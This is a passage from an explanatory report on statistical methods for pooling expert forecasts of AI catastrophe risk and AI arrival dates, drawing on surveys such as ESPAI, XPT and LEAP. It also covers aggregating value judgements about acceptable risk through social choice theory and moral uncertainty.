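| Replace with 0.1% | 4.4% |
| Replace with 0.01% | 2.8% |
| Replace with one in a million | 1.1% |
| Replace with one in a billion | 0.29% |
| Keep 0% | 0% |

With A's zero included, the mean is 17.2% and the median is 5%. The limit has less effect in a larger panel, but it still matters. If all 169 XPT forecasters answered the question, replacing the seven zeros with one in a billion instead of one in a thousand would cut the pooled odds by 44%, and by more if fewer people answered.

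Adamczewski considers this choice too subjective for a headline figure. He also found informally that the mean of the ESPAI curves roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. Using the mean was therefore much like treating every answer below 10% as 10%, which discards a lot of information if the low answers are reliable.

The most confident sceptics may be overconfident. The XPT's superforecasters were far too sceptical about AI winning Olympiad gold. Although that forecast was about progress rather than extinction, it is a reason not to let the most confident sceptics dominate the aggregate. The geometric mean of odds is equally sensitive to overconfidence at the other end. If E answered 99.9% instead of 60%, the geometric mean would rise from 4.4% to 14.4%, while the arithmetic mean would rise from 17.2% to 25.2%.

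An answer of 50% given out of ignorance distorts the mean more than the geometric mean of odds. If four people say 5% and a fifth, who has no idea, says 50%, the mean is 14% and the geometric mean of odds is 8.7%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the same effect in repeated forecasts by an AI system when one of five attempts fails. The median would still be 5%, so it is attractive when a survey contains careless answers of every kind.

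### Tests on resolved questions

Arithmetic guarantees part of the benefit of averaging. The mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the experts' own Brier scores. For the five experts, it is better by 0.051 whether or not the catastrophe happens. The geometric mean of odds has the same guarantee for the *log score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened (lower is better). Its log score is better than the experts' average by 0.196, again whatever the outcome. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) generalises this link between scoring rules and pools. These guarantees only compare each pool with the experts' average score, so they don't show which pooling rule is more accurate.

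Evidence from real forecasts mildly favours averaging log-odds. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested their rule, an extremised average of log-odds, on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. It beat several widely used alternatives. The next table covers about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The last two columns give more weight to recent forecasts.

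| Rule | Brier score | Log score | Brier score, recency-weighted | Log score, recency-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, extremised by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median on both scores, but giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the aggregation rule. Any of these rules predicts much better than a typical individual forecaster. On 650 Metaculus questions in *Kairosis* (2024), individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.179, while the median forecast scored 0.138.

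The results for extremising are less encouraging. A factor of 2.5 made the log score worse, because that score penalises confident mistakes severely. A factor of 1.5 did well on recent questions, but an analyst can always find a factor that would have worked in the past. When the analyst chose the factor for each question using only the previous 100 questions, the result was about as accurate as the plain geometric mean of odds. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor fitted to their early forecasts would have been too large for the later ones.

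Some tests find almost no difference between the rules. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, eleven groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and the mean and the geometric mean of odds performed about equally well. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports Brier scores of 0.197 for the median and 0.194 for the geometric mean of odds when pooling forecasts from three AI models. This gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

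Much of this may not carry over to AI catastrophe. Seaver's probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, and the Metaculus comparison used a scale from 1% to 99%. The rules differ most outside those ranges, where many XPT forecasts fall. The average Metaculus forecast in *Kairosis* was about 44%, so either outcome was quite likely on most of those questions.

Testing the rules on rare events would take a very long record, since distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 requires thousands of resolved cases. A short record favours whichever rule gives the lowest numbers, because most rare events don't happen. Suppose many panels gave the same five answers about different events. The geometric mean of odds (4.4%) would get a better log score than the mean (17.2%) unless more than about one in ten of the events occurred. AI catastrophe is a single event, and nobody knows whether its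 probability is above or below that rate.

### When the decision depends on expected loss

Defenders of the mean argue that probabilities, not log-odds, are the right scale for decisions. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a safeguard that costs $100 billion would prevent it with certainty. The expected loss without the safeguard is the probability times $1 trillion, so the safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above 10%. The expected loss is $172 billion using the mean, $50 billion using the median, and $44 billion using the geometric mean of odds, so the safeguard is worth buying only if the forecasts are combined with the mean.

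The argument is strongest if one of the five experts is right and each is equally likely to be the one. The expected loss is then $1 billion if A is right, $10 billion if B is, $50 billion if C is, $200 billion if D is and $600 billion if E is, for an average of $172 billion. If A now answers one in a million, A's figure drops from $1 billion to $1 million. That should hardly affect anyone's budget, but the geometric mean of odds would cut the expected loss by $32 billion, to $11 billion. Such a cut makes sense only if A's new confidence is evidence that D and E are wrong.

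Expected loss alone does not settle how to combine the probabilities, though, because it is proportional to the probability the decision-maker ought to believe, which depends on how the experts' evidence is related. If the evidence is independent, averaging gives the wrong probability and can lead to the wrong decision. In one of Tammet and colleagues' simulations, a system had to decide whether to send possibly faulty answers for review, which carried a fifth of the loss of releasing a fault. With independent evidence, deciding by the mean led to an avoidable loss of 0.182 per case, compared with 0.165 for the correct rule. For two forecasters, the mean and the correct rule always recommend the same action when the threshold for acting is 50%, but they can differ at other thresholds. Decisions about catastrophes usually have thresholds far below 50%.

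A single high answer can also dominate the mean. E accounts for $600 billion of the five figures' $861 billion total, or 70%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look worth buying. Another commenter replies with an example in which nine people think you are very unlikely to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, because long sequences rarely match. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers are the same in both examples, but the tenth person should be believed only in the second.

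Disagreements about AI risk seem to come more from competing accounts of the future than from independent pieces of evidence. Debate hardly moved the XPT's experts and superforecasters, which suggests that they interpret largely shared evidence differently. If they mean the same event by "catastrophe", the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is therefore a reasonable starting point for calculating expected losses, provided that someone checks the reasons behind the highest answers. The geometric mean of odds has better support for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, where the experts have a track record and their answers are less extreme.

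A decision-maker can also check whether the choice of rule changes the decision. The safeguard is worth buying at $30 billion under the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, and at $300 billion under none of them. But if A answers one in a million, the safeguard is no longer worth even $30 billion under the geometric mean of odds, so it makes sense to ask A for reasons before turning it down.

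## Building an aggregate timeline from date forecasts

A timeline is harder to pool than the chance of a single event because each respondent's forecast includes a probability for every future year. Researchers therefore ask each respondent for a few points on this curve, estimate the rest, and combine the curves. This method gave a date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 ESPAI. A reanalysis of the same survey that also counts the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) gives 2073.

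### From three answers to a curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance that HLMI will be feasible within 3 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 100. Before using the 2023 answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues removed those from 196 people whose probabilities fell in later years, because the chance that something has already happened cannot fall over time. They also read "2033" as 10 years and entered "never" as 100 million years.

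Each person's three points must be turned into a full curve before everyone's answers can be combined, because half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. The fixed years also differ between questions. The HLMI question uses 40 years where the FAOL question uses 50, because of a mistake in an early round that AI Impacts has kept for consistency.

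To fill in the curves, the survey team uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable settings. The chance that the milestone arrives around year *t*, counted from the survey, is proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. Stretching multiplies every date by the same factor, so it can't change the ratio between two dates. Only *k* can do that. In the example above, the 50% date is 6.7 times the 10% date, which forces *k* to be about 0.99. With that *k*, the 90% date has to be 3.3 times the 50% date, or 67 years. The respondent wrote 100. Three dates contain two independent ratios, and a single setting can rarely match both.

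The fitting method then determines which points the curve misses. The survey team's version minimises the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, so a miss of seven percentage points counts the same at 90% as at 50%. A curve through the example's two earlier points gives 97% at 100 years instead of 90%, and those seven points raise the odds from 9:1 to about 30:1.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data in December 2024 and found that the worst fits matched two of the three points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, multiplying the odds by 777. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

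Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass smoothly through all three points. The method is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public. A flexible curve preserves the respondent's answers, though its shape between and beyond the three points is still a guess.

Even so, the aggregate hardly moved, and Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why. Part of the reason must be that most of the gamma fits were acceptable. Another part is probably that when probabilities are averaged, the effect of an error depends on its size in percentage points, not in odds. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in some year, the mean for that year would be only 1.5 points too high. The median wouldn't change unless the errors moved someone's curve across it.

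### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

An analyst can plot all the curves on one chart, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. The curves can then be combined vertically, by averaging the probabilities people give for a given year, or horizontally, by averaging the years in which people reach a given probability.

The direction matters a great deal with the mean. Suppose Mara's probability climbs steadily from 0% today to 100% in 10 years, and Nils's does the same over 100 years. The table shows how many years each curve takes to reach 20%, 50% and 80%.

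| Probability | Mara | Nils | Mean of probabilities | Mean of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 20 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 50% | 5 | 50 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 80 | 60 | 44 |

Mara's probability rises by ten percentage points a year and Nils's by one, so their mean rises by 5.5 points a year and reaches 50% after 9.1 years. After year 10, Mara's probability stays at 100%, so the mean rises by only half a point a year. This makes the forecast very wide, with 20% reached after 3.6 years and 80% after 60. Averaging the years at which they reach each probability instead gives a steady climb over 55 years, as if Mara and Nils had compromised.

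The vertical mean makes sense if Mara and Nils have conflicting accounts of the future and nobody knows which is right. The milestone may well then come within a decade or after half a century, and a compromise date of 27.5 years doesn't show either possibility.

A mean of years has a worse problem, because a single very distant date can dominate it. If Nils changes his answer to "never" and the analyst enters it as 100 million years, the mean year for every probability jumps to about 50 million. The vertical mean is less sensitive to such an answer. Nils now contributes 0% in every year, so the mean can't rise above 50%, but in a survey of 1,000 people a single "never" would lower it by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

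This happened in the 2023 data. The table, from Adamczewski, covers respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities.

| Milestone | Probability | Mean answer (years) | Median answer (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 41 | 5 |
| HLMI | 50% | 1,310 | 20 |
| HLMI | 90% | 457,000 | 50 |
| FAOL | 10% | 508,000 | 40 |
| FAOL | 50% | 784,000 | 70 |
| FAOL | 90% | 1,010,000 | 100 |

If "never" is coded as 100 million years and eight people in a thousand give that answer, the mean forecast is about 800,000 years, even if the other 992 all expect the milestone next year.

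The median avoids the problem, and it also gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities or over dates. An example needs a third person, because the median of two numbers is their mean. The third person, Olga, has a probability that climbs steadily to 100% over 40 years. In year 10 the three probabilities are 100%, 25% and 10%, so the median is Olga's 25%. The three dates for reaching 25% are 2.5, 10 and 25 years, so the median is Olga's year 10, which is the same point on the curve.

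Adamczewski suspected that this holds in general but had no proof. It is easy to prove for an odd number of respondents. If most respondents give 2050 a probability of at least 30%, the median probability for 2050 is at least 30%. Their forecasts also reach 30% by 2050, so the median year for 30% is 2050 or earlier. With an even number of respondents, averaging the two middle answers can make the two methods give different results, though this will rarely matter in a large sample.

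### What changed in the reanalysis

Grace and colleagues published separate vertical-mean curves for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski merged the HLMI and FAOL answers and took the median. The table uses the 2023 survey and gives the year in which each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

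(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for the 50% date of FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Nearly all of the 26-year shift in the central date, from 2047 to 2073, comes from merging the HLMI forecasts with the much later FAOL forecasts, rather than from using the median. When Adamczewski applied the median to each question separately, the central dates stayed close to the published ones.

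Using the median instead of the mean matters further from the centre. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight, so a merged mean in any year would be halfway between the two published curves. In 2048, the HLMI curve is at about 50% and the FAOL curve is just under 20%, so the merged mean would be about 35%. In 2110, they are at 80% and 50%, so it would be 65%.

| | HLMI, mean | Merged, mean | Merged, median |
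|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2048 | 50% | about 35% | 20% |
| Chance by 2110 | 80% | 65% | over 80% |

Merging lowers the probability in both years. Taking the median lowers it further in 2048 but raises it above its pre-merging level in 2110. For every milestone examined, including the automation of truck drivers and surgeons, Adamczewski likewise found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes the forecast look more certain.

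That confidence is partly an illusion. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers form one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so the median mostly depends on which cluster is slightly larger. Suppose 51 people say 5% and 49 say 95%. The median is 5%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean only moves from 49% to 51%.

The mean also has a weakness at late dates. If a fifth of respondents think FAOL will never happen, the mean can't rise above 80%, however certain everyone else is. The date of 2843 mainly reflects a sizeable minority who expect FAOL extremely late or not at all, and it is a poor guide to when the typical respondent expects it.

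Adamczewski rates the effect of using the median as high and reports "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. The median was chosen only because it conveniently gives the same answer whether one aggregates probabilities for a given year or years for a given probability. For planning over the next few decades, the mean seems better because it gives weight to the minority who expect HLMI soon. The difference between 35% and 20% should matter to a government that wants to be ready in time.

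### Should HLMI and FAOL be merged?

Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in merging the questions. The best argument for merging them is that most readers hear only the earlier date, the one for HLMI, even though publishing both was supposed to convey the uncertainty. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that report a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them give only the HLMI date, and one gives both.

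*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also gives 2047 as its headline figure and calls it a "median estimate". This label is misleading because 2047 is when the *mean* of the HLMI curves crosses 50%, which isn't the same as the median respondent's date. For example, among people who named a year for 50%, the median answer was 20 years, while the mean curve for the same group crosses 50% after 17.

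Adamczewski also points out that the published curves already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which are far apart too. Anyone who objects to merging on principle should therefore want four curves instead of two.

But those two formats ask about the same event, and HLMI and FAOL may not. Besides the differences in question order and in the assumption about undisrupted science, Grace and colleagues learned from test interviews that people may think of physical work when they imagine automating an occupation but not when they imagine automating a task. Some may also take FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, although the question asks only whether they could. If respondents read the questions in these ways, the HLMI group was forecasting capable software and the FAOL group was forecasting widespread use of robots at work, so a date between their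 forecasts would not answer either question.

The equal weights are another arbitrary choice, since nothing in the data shows which weighting is right. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give them half the weight. Counting each answer once would give HLMI 69% of the weight and make the merged date earlier.

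Merging the two curves is defensible when a headline has room for only one result, since it at least stops people from choosing the date they like. Otherwise, it is better to print the curves side by side. The gap between them is among the survey's most informative results because it shows how unsettled these forecasts are, and merging hides it. Portfolio still gives separate dates for the December 2024 round.

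### How LEAP pools its forecasts

For most quantities, LEAP's panellists give only a median and two quartiles, so half of each person's probability lies outside the range they state. The Forecasting Research Institute fits a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one. It then takes a weighted vertical mean of the fitted distributions, giving computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists a quarter of the weight each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that the results may be less reliable in the tails, where the fit extrapolates.

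The pooled distribution makes it possible to separate disagreement from uncertainty. The calculation uses a standard identity:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Mara's forecast has a variance of 8 and Nils's has a variance of 833, for an average of 421. Their mean dates are 5 and 50 years away, each 22.5 years from the midpoint, which adds 22.5², or 506. So 45% of the total variance is uncertainty within each person's forecast and 55% is disagreement between them. Across the LEAP questions that allow this calculation, the corresponding shares among experts are 49% and 51%.

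LEAP's pooled distributions are not necessarily its most accurate forecasts. If each expert's middle 50% range already contains the truth half the time, adding the disagreement between experts makes the pooled range too wide, so it contains the truth more than half the time. For AI, the extra width may be worth accepting, because both experts and superforecasters have been too confident that progress would be slow.

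For headline results, LEAP instead takes the median answer for each quartile, which amounts to a horizontal median. For the spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The table converts the conditional probabilities to unconditional ones by multiplying them by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100.

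| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The last column is approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. In that column, the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

LEAP's date for AGI is some 15 years later than ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and should be easier to meet. The wording may explain part of the gap. ESPAI's question is about what will be feasible, whereas LEAP's requires a commercial product and the agreement of most of the panel. The surveys also have different respondents and combine their answers differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much LEAP's experts and ESPAI's researchers disagree.

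One forecast from the same wave suggests that the panel's dates may be too late. LEAP asked for the length of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's year-end forecast and about 20 minutes short of the experts'.

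### Reporting a curve

The curve behind the 2047 date gives a 20% chance that HLMI arrives by 2031 and a 20% chance that it arrives after 2110 or never. People who see only the single date may take it as a prediction that HLMI will arrive in about that year. Adamczewski therefore recommends giving at least two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, along with the range of opinion among experts.

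For the merged 2023 data, that means reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range of answers matters as much as the dates. For 2048, at least a quarter of respondents gave a chance of 1% or less, while at least another quarter gave 60% or more. For 2103, the middle half of respondents gave anything from 25% to 100%, so at least a quarter were practically certain, which is hard to justify for any forecast 80 years ahead.

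Adamczewski's shortest summary is that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This is too short, because the interval contains only 60% of the probability and a reader could easily miss the 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible before 2048.

The published charts can make it look as though respondents nearly agree, because the 95% confidence band around the mean curve is narrow. That band shows how precisely the sample estimates the mean. It shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree as much as ever, which is why it was thinner in 2023 than in 2022. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, so Adamczewski shades the middle 50% instead.

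Some of the spread in even the middle 50% comes from question wording rather than differences of opinion, because that group combines people who answered in different formats and, in the merged version, people who answered different questions. Publishing the quartiles separately for each version would show how much the wording contributes.

A report should also give the date of the survey. Between 2016 and December 2024, the central date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The expected wait shrank by 27 years, from 45 to 18, because eight years had also passed between the surveys.

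## Aggregating value judgements

A pooled forecast can be judged by how close it comes to what happens. There is no such test for value judgements, so aggregating them needs a different justification, for example that a majority would accept the result or that it does the most good overall.

Suppose an AI system would certainly prevent most deaths from cancer, but using it would carry some risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million people. What is the highest acceptable risk? The question states both the benefit and the harm, so respondents don't need to forecast either. Five people answer 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 3.2%. If the last person answers 50% instead, the mean rises to about 11.2% but the median stays at 1%.

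Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, put a similar question to 111 American security specialists, asking what risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. If the other 15% chose something between 1% and 5%, the median among those who named a limit lies in that range. The median for the whole group could be anywhere from below 1% to about 5%, depending on what the undecided would have said.

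That question still mixes facts with values because it leaves out the size of the benefits. Two people with the same values will accept different risks if one expects AI leadership to double the country's income and the other expects little from it.

The survey also compared people's limits with their own forecasts of a catastrophe by 2050. Its headline result is that 61% put the risk at or above the level they find acceptable. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), omits that only 56 people gave figures for both. Of those 56, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The nine could include someone who expects a 2% risk and would accept 4%, so the answers establish only that 45% of the 56 expect more risk than they would accept.

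### Majority votes and exaggeration

Possible risk limits lie on a line from 0% to 100%. Preferences over these limits are *single-peaked* if each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains the result.

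In the five-answer example, the three people whose favourites are 1% or lower would vote against replacing 1% with 5%, and the three whose favourites are 1% or higher would vote against replacing it with 0.1%. The mean of 3.2% would also lose to the median of 1%, by three votes to two.

Black's argument depends only on the order of the options, not on how one measures the distance between them. The median of the five percentages is 1% on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, but the mean changes with the scale. Averaging the percentages gives 3.2%, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.35%, and it is hard to say which scale is right for acceptable risk.

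The median also removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the organisers report the mean, the person who wants a 10% limit can answer 43.9% and get exactly 10%. The person who wants 0.001% can lower the mean by only 0.0002 percentage points, even by answering 0%. Averaging therefore favours people who want a loose limit and are willing to overstate it. Under the median, the person who wants 10% gains nothing by answering 43.9%, and answering below 1% would only move the result further from what they want.

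In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) proved a more general result for surveys in which people report only their favourite option. Suppose a rule for combining their answers treats everyone alike, gives no one a reason to lie, and never picks an option when another would suit some people better and nobody worse. Then the rule must take the median of the real answers and a smaller number of fixed ballots that the organisers add in advance.

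For questions about risk, fixed ballots can make the rule stricter. Adding two ballots of 0% to the five answers moves the median to 0.1%, the highest limit that at least four of the five people accept. Adding four moves it to 0.001%, the highest limit that all five accept. These stricter rules resist exaggeration just as well as the ordinary median. Someone who thinks a bare majority has no right to expose everyone else to a catastrophe could reasonably prefer one of them, although 0.1% would lose to 1% in a majority vote.

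Both results assume single-peaked preferences, which some people may not have. A nationalist might want a 10% limit so that their country leads in AI, but prefer 0.001% to 1% because a half-hearted programme would bring danger without the lead. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if people can rank the options in any order, every rule that always picks a single winner and lets at least three options win will sometimes reward lying, unless it lets one person decide.

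### Several questions at once

AI policy involves more than one number. Suppose three people each propose two budgets, in billions of dollars, one for AI safety research and one for helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. Each person prefers packages closer to their own, measured by straight-line distance on a chart with one programme on each axis.

| | Safety research | Help for workers |
|---|---|---|
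| Petra | 0 | 0 |
| Quentin | 10 | 0 |
| Rosa | 0 | 10 |
| Median for each programme | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three want to spend $10 billion, but the medians add up to zero. Quentin and Rosa would both prefer $5 billion for each programme to no spending. But Petra and Quentin would vote to replace that package with $4 billion for safety research alone, and Petra and Rosa would then vote to replace that with no spending. Each of the three packages therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others.

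The result depends on the choice of axes, even when the people and their preferences stay the same. If the organisers ask for the total budget and the difference between the two programmes, the median total is $10 billion and the median difference is zero, so each programme gets $5 billion.

Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, proved that this problem is hard to avoid when people judge packages by straight-line distance from their ideal. The theorem covers rules that treat everyone alike and never reward lying. The rules must also choose any package that everyone names as their ideal, move the outcome by the same amount as the ideals when all of them shift together, and limit how far one person can move the outcome. For three people, the only such rules take the median along each of a fixed set of perpendicular axes. The organisers can choose the axes, and in this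 example that choice determines whether the group spends nothing or $10 billion.

Another option is the *geometric median*, the package with the smallest total distance from everyone's ideal. Here, each programme would get about $2.1 billion. But *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) concludes that this method protects less well against exaggeration than taking the median for each dimension separately.

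The mean package, $3.3 billion for each programme, also has some support. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. Three people as divided as these don't meet the conditions, since two of them can always form a 67% majority. A large population with many people near the middle might meet them.

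### Averaging utilities

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people care. Suppose Petra, Quentin and Rosa rate two policies from 0 to 100. Petra gives a delay in AI development 90 and no delay 10. Quentin and Rosa each give the delay 40 and no delay 60. A majority opposes the delay, but the delay's average rating is 57, against 43 for no delay. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, when people have different amounts at stake in a choice between two options, weighting each vote by the voter's stake gives the highest total benefit. Petra's stake is 80 points and the others' are 20 each, so the delay would win.

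The best-known argument for adding up benefits comes from the economist John Harsanyi in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, first published in 1955. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by a person's own preferences. Harsanyi's theorem has three main premises:

- Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory, so a fifty-fifty gamble is worth exactly halfway between its two outcomes.
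- The preferences that guide society follow the same theory.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent too.

The third premise means that the social value of an option can depend only on the individual utilities. By the other two, a fifty-fifty gamble lies halfway between its outcomes on each person's scale and also on society's. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect any choice, the only formula that always preserves these halfway points is a weighted sum:

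social utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem's premises don't determine the weights. Using equal weights also requires assuming that everyone counts alike and that one unit of utility means the same for everyone. The theorem also assumes that people agree on the probabilities, but AI researchers disagree about them.

Averaging people's utilities can give a different result from averaging the limits they name. If each person's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance between the chosen limit and their favourite, total dissatisfaction is lowest at the median. For the five respondents, the distances add up to 14.9 percentage points from the median and 17.1 from the mean. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the total is lowest at the mean. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's argument could therefore support either statistic, and to choose between them would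 have to ask people how much they mind limits other than their own.

The main objection is that different people's utilities may not be comparable. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, which show how much a person cares about one outcome compared with another, but not how much they care compared with someone else. If all of Petra's utilities were multiplied by ten, they would describe the same choices but give her ten times the influence on the sum.

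One remedy is to stretch each person's ratings so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 100. Petra then gives the delay 100 and no delay 0, while Quentin and Rosa give the reverse, so no delay wins. This gives everyone an equal say, but it erases differences in how much they care, which the ratings were meant to capture. If the organisers don't stretch the ratings, Quentin can still get the same result by claiming to rate no delay 100 and the delay 0.

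Refusing all comparisons between people also limits how their values can be aggregated. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into a consistent social ranking while meeting a short list of modest conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen showed that replacing the rankings with utilities doesn't help unless the utilities are comparable in some way. People make rough comparisons every day, such as when they judge that one person's broken leg is worse than another's missed train. These judgements may be good enough to rule out some policies, but they are too rough to settle a close vote.

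Ratings in an expert survey also differ from the individual well-being that Harsanyi wanted to add up. A security specialist who rates a policy 80 is giving an opinion about what society should do. Adding up 111 such opinions doesn't show how well off the policy would leave the billions of people it affects.

### One person's moral uncertainty

The members of a group can disagree about values even if each is certain. A single person can also be unsure which moral view is right, which philosophers call *moral uncertainty*. This matters here because a decision-maker who reads a survey of values may also be unsure what is right.

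The most widely discussed approach is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend at book length. Each moral theory scores every option, and the decision-maker weights the scores by their confidence in each theory:

expected choiceworthiness = Σ (confidence in theory × theory's score for the option)

Suppose a minister is 60% confident that only people alive today matter and 40% confident that future generations matter just as much.

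| | Full speed | Slower, with tests | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today (60%) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Future generations too (40%) | −100 | −5 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −34 | 2.8 | 0 |

The minister should choose slower development, although the theory they find more plausible favours full speed.

Newberry and Ord (2021) discuss two objections in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. One is that there is no agreed way to put the scores of different theories on one scale, which is the same difficulty as comparing people's utilities. The other is that a theory that assigns enormous stakes to a decision can dominate it even if the minister hardly believes the theory. If the second theory's scores were 1,000 times larger, the minister should choose a halt even if their confidence in that theory fell to 1%.

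Newberry and Ord's alternative is an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the minister's confidence in it. Bostrom (2009) had proposed the idea as "a kind of metaphor". In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

If the minister's 60 and 40 delegates all voted for their favourites, there would be a 60% chance of full speed and a 40% chance of a halt. That lottery is worth 6 to the first group and −60 to the second. Slower development is worth 8 to the first group and −5 to the second, so both gain by agreeing to vote for it. Multiplying the second theory's scores by 1,000 doesn't change the deal, because each group compares only its own scores. If the second theory had only one delegate in a hundred, the other 99 could expect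 9.9 from the lottery and would have no reason to accept slower development, which is worth 8 to them.

The parliament's decisions can form a cycle, as the budget votes did. If it takes decisions one at a time, delegates also can't give way on a matter minor to them in return for support on one they care about more. Newberry and Ord note that a single vote on all of life's decisions would solve this but be far too complicated to carry out.

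One person's moral uncertainty and moral disagreement among citizens look alike mathematically, but the weights mean different things. A minister who is 90% confident in one moral theory has a good reason to give the other theory less weight. A government can't discount the views of a tenth of its citizens as 10% likely to be right, because each citizen has a claim to an equal say whether or not they are right. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) brings together research on what one person should do when unsure about morality and how a state can justify its laws to people who disagree.

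### When a survey is evidence about what is right

A minister who is unsure what level of risk is acceptable might treat the survey's median answer as evidence. This makes sense only if the question has a right answer, the respondents do better than chance at finding it, and they form their views at least partly independently.

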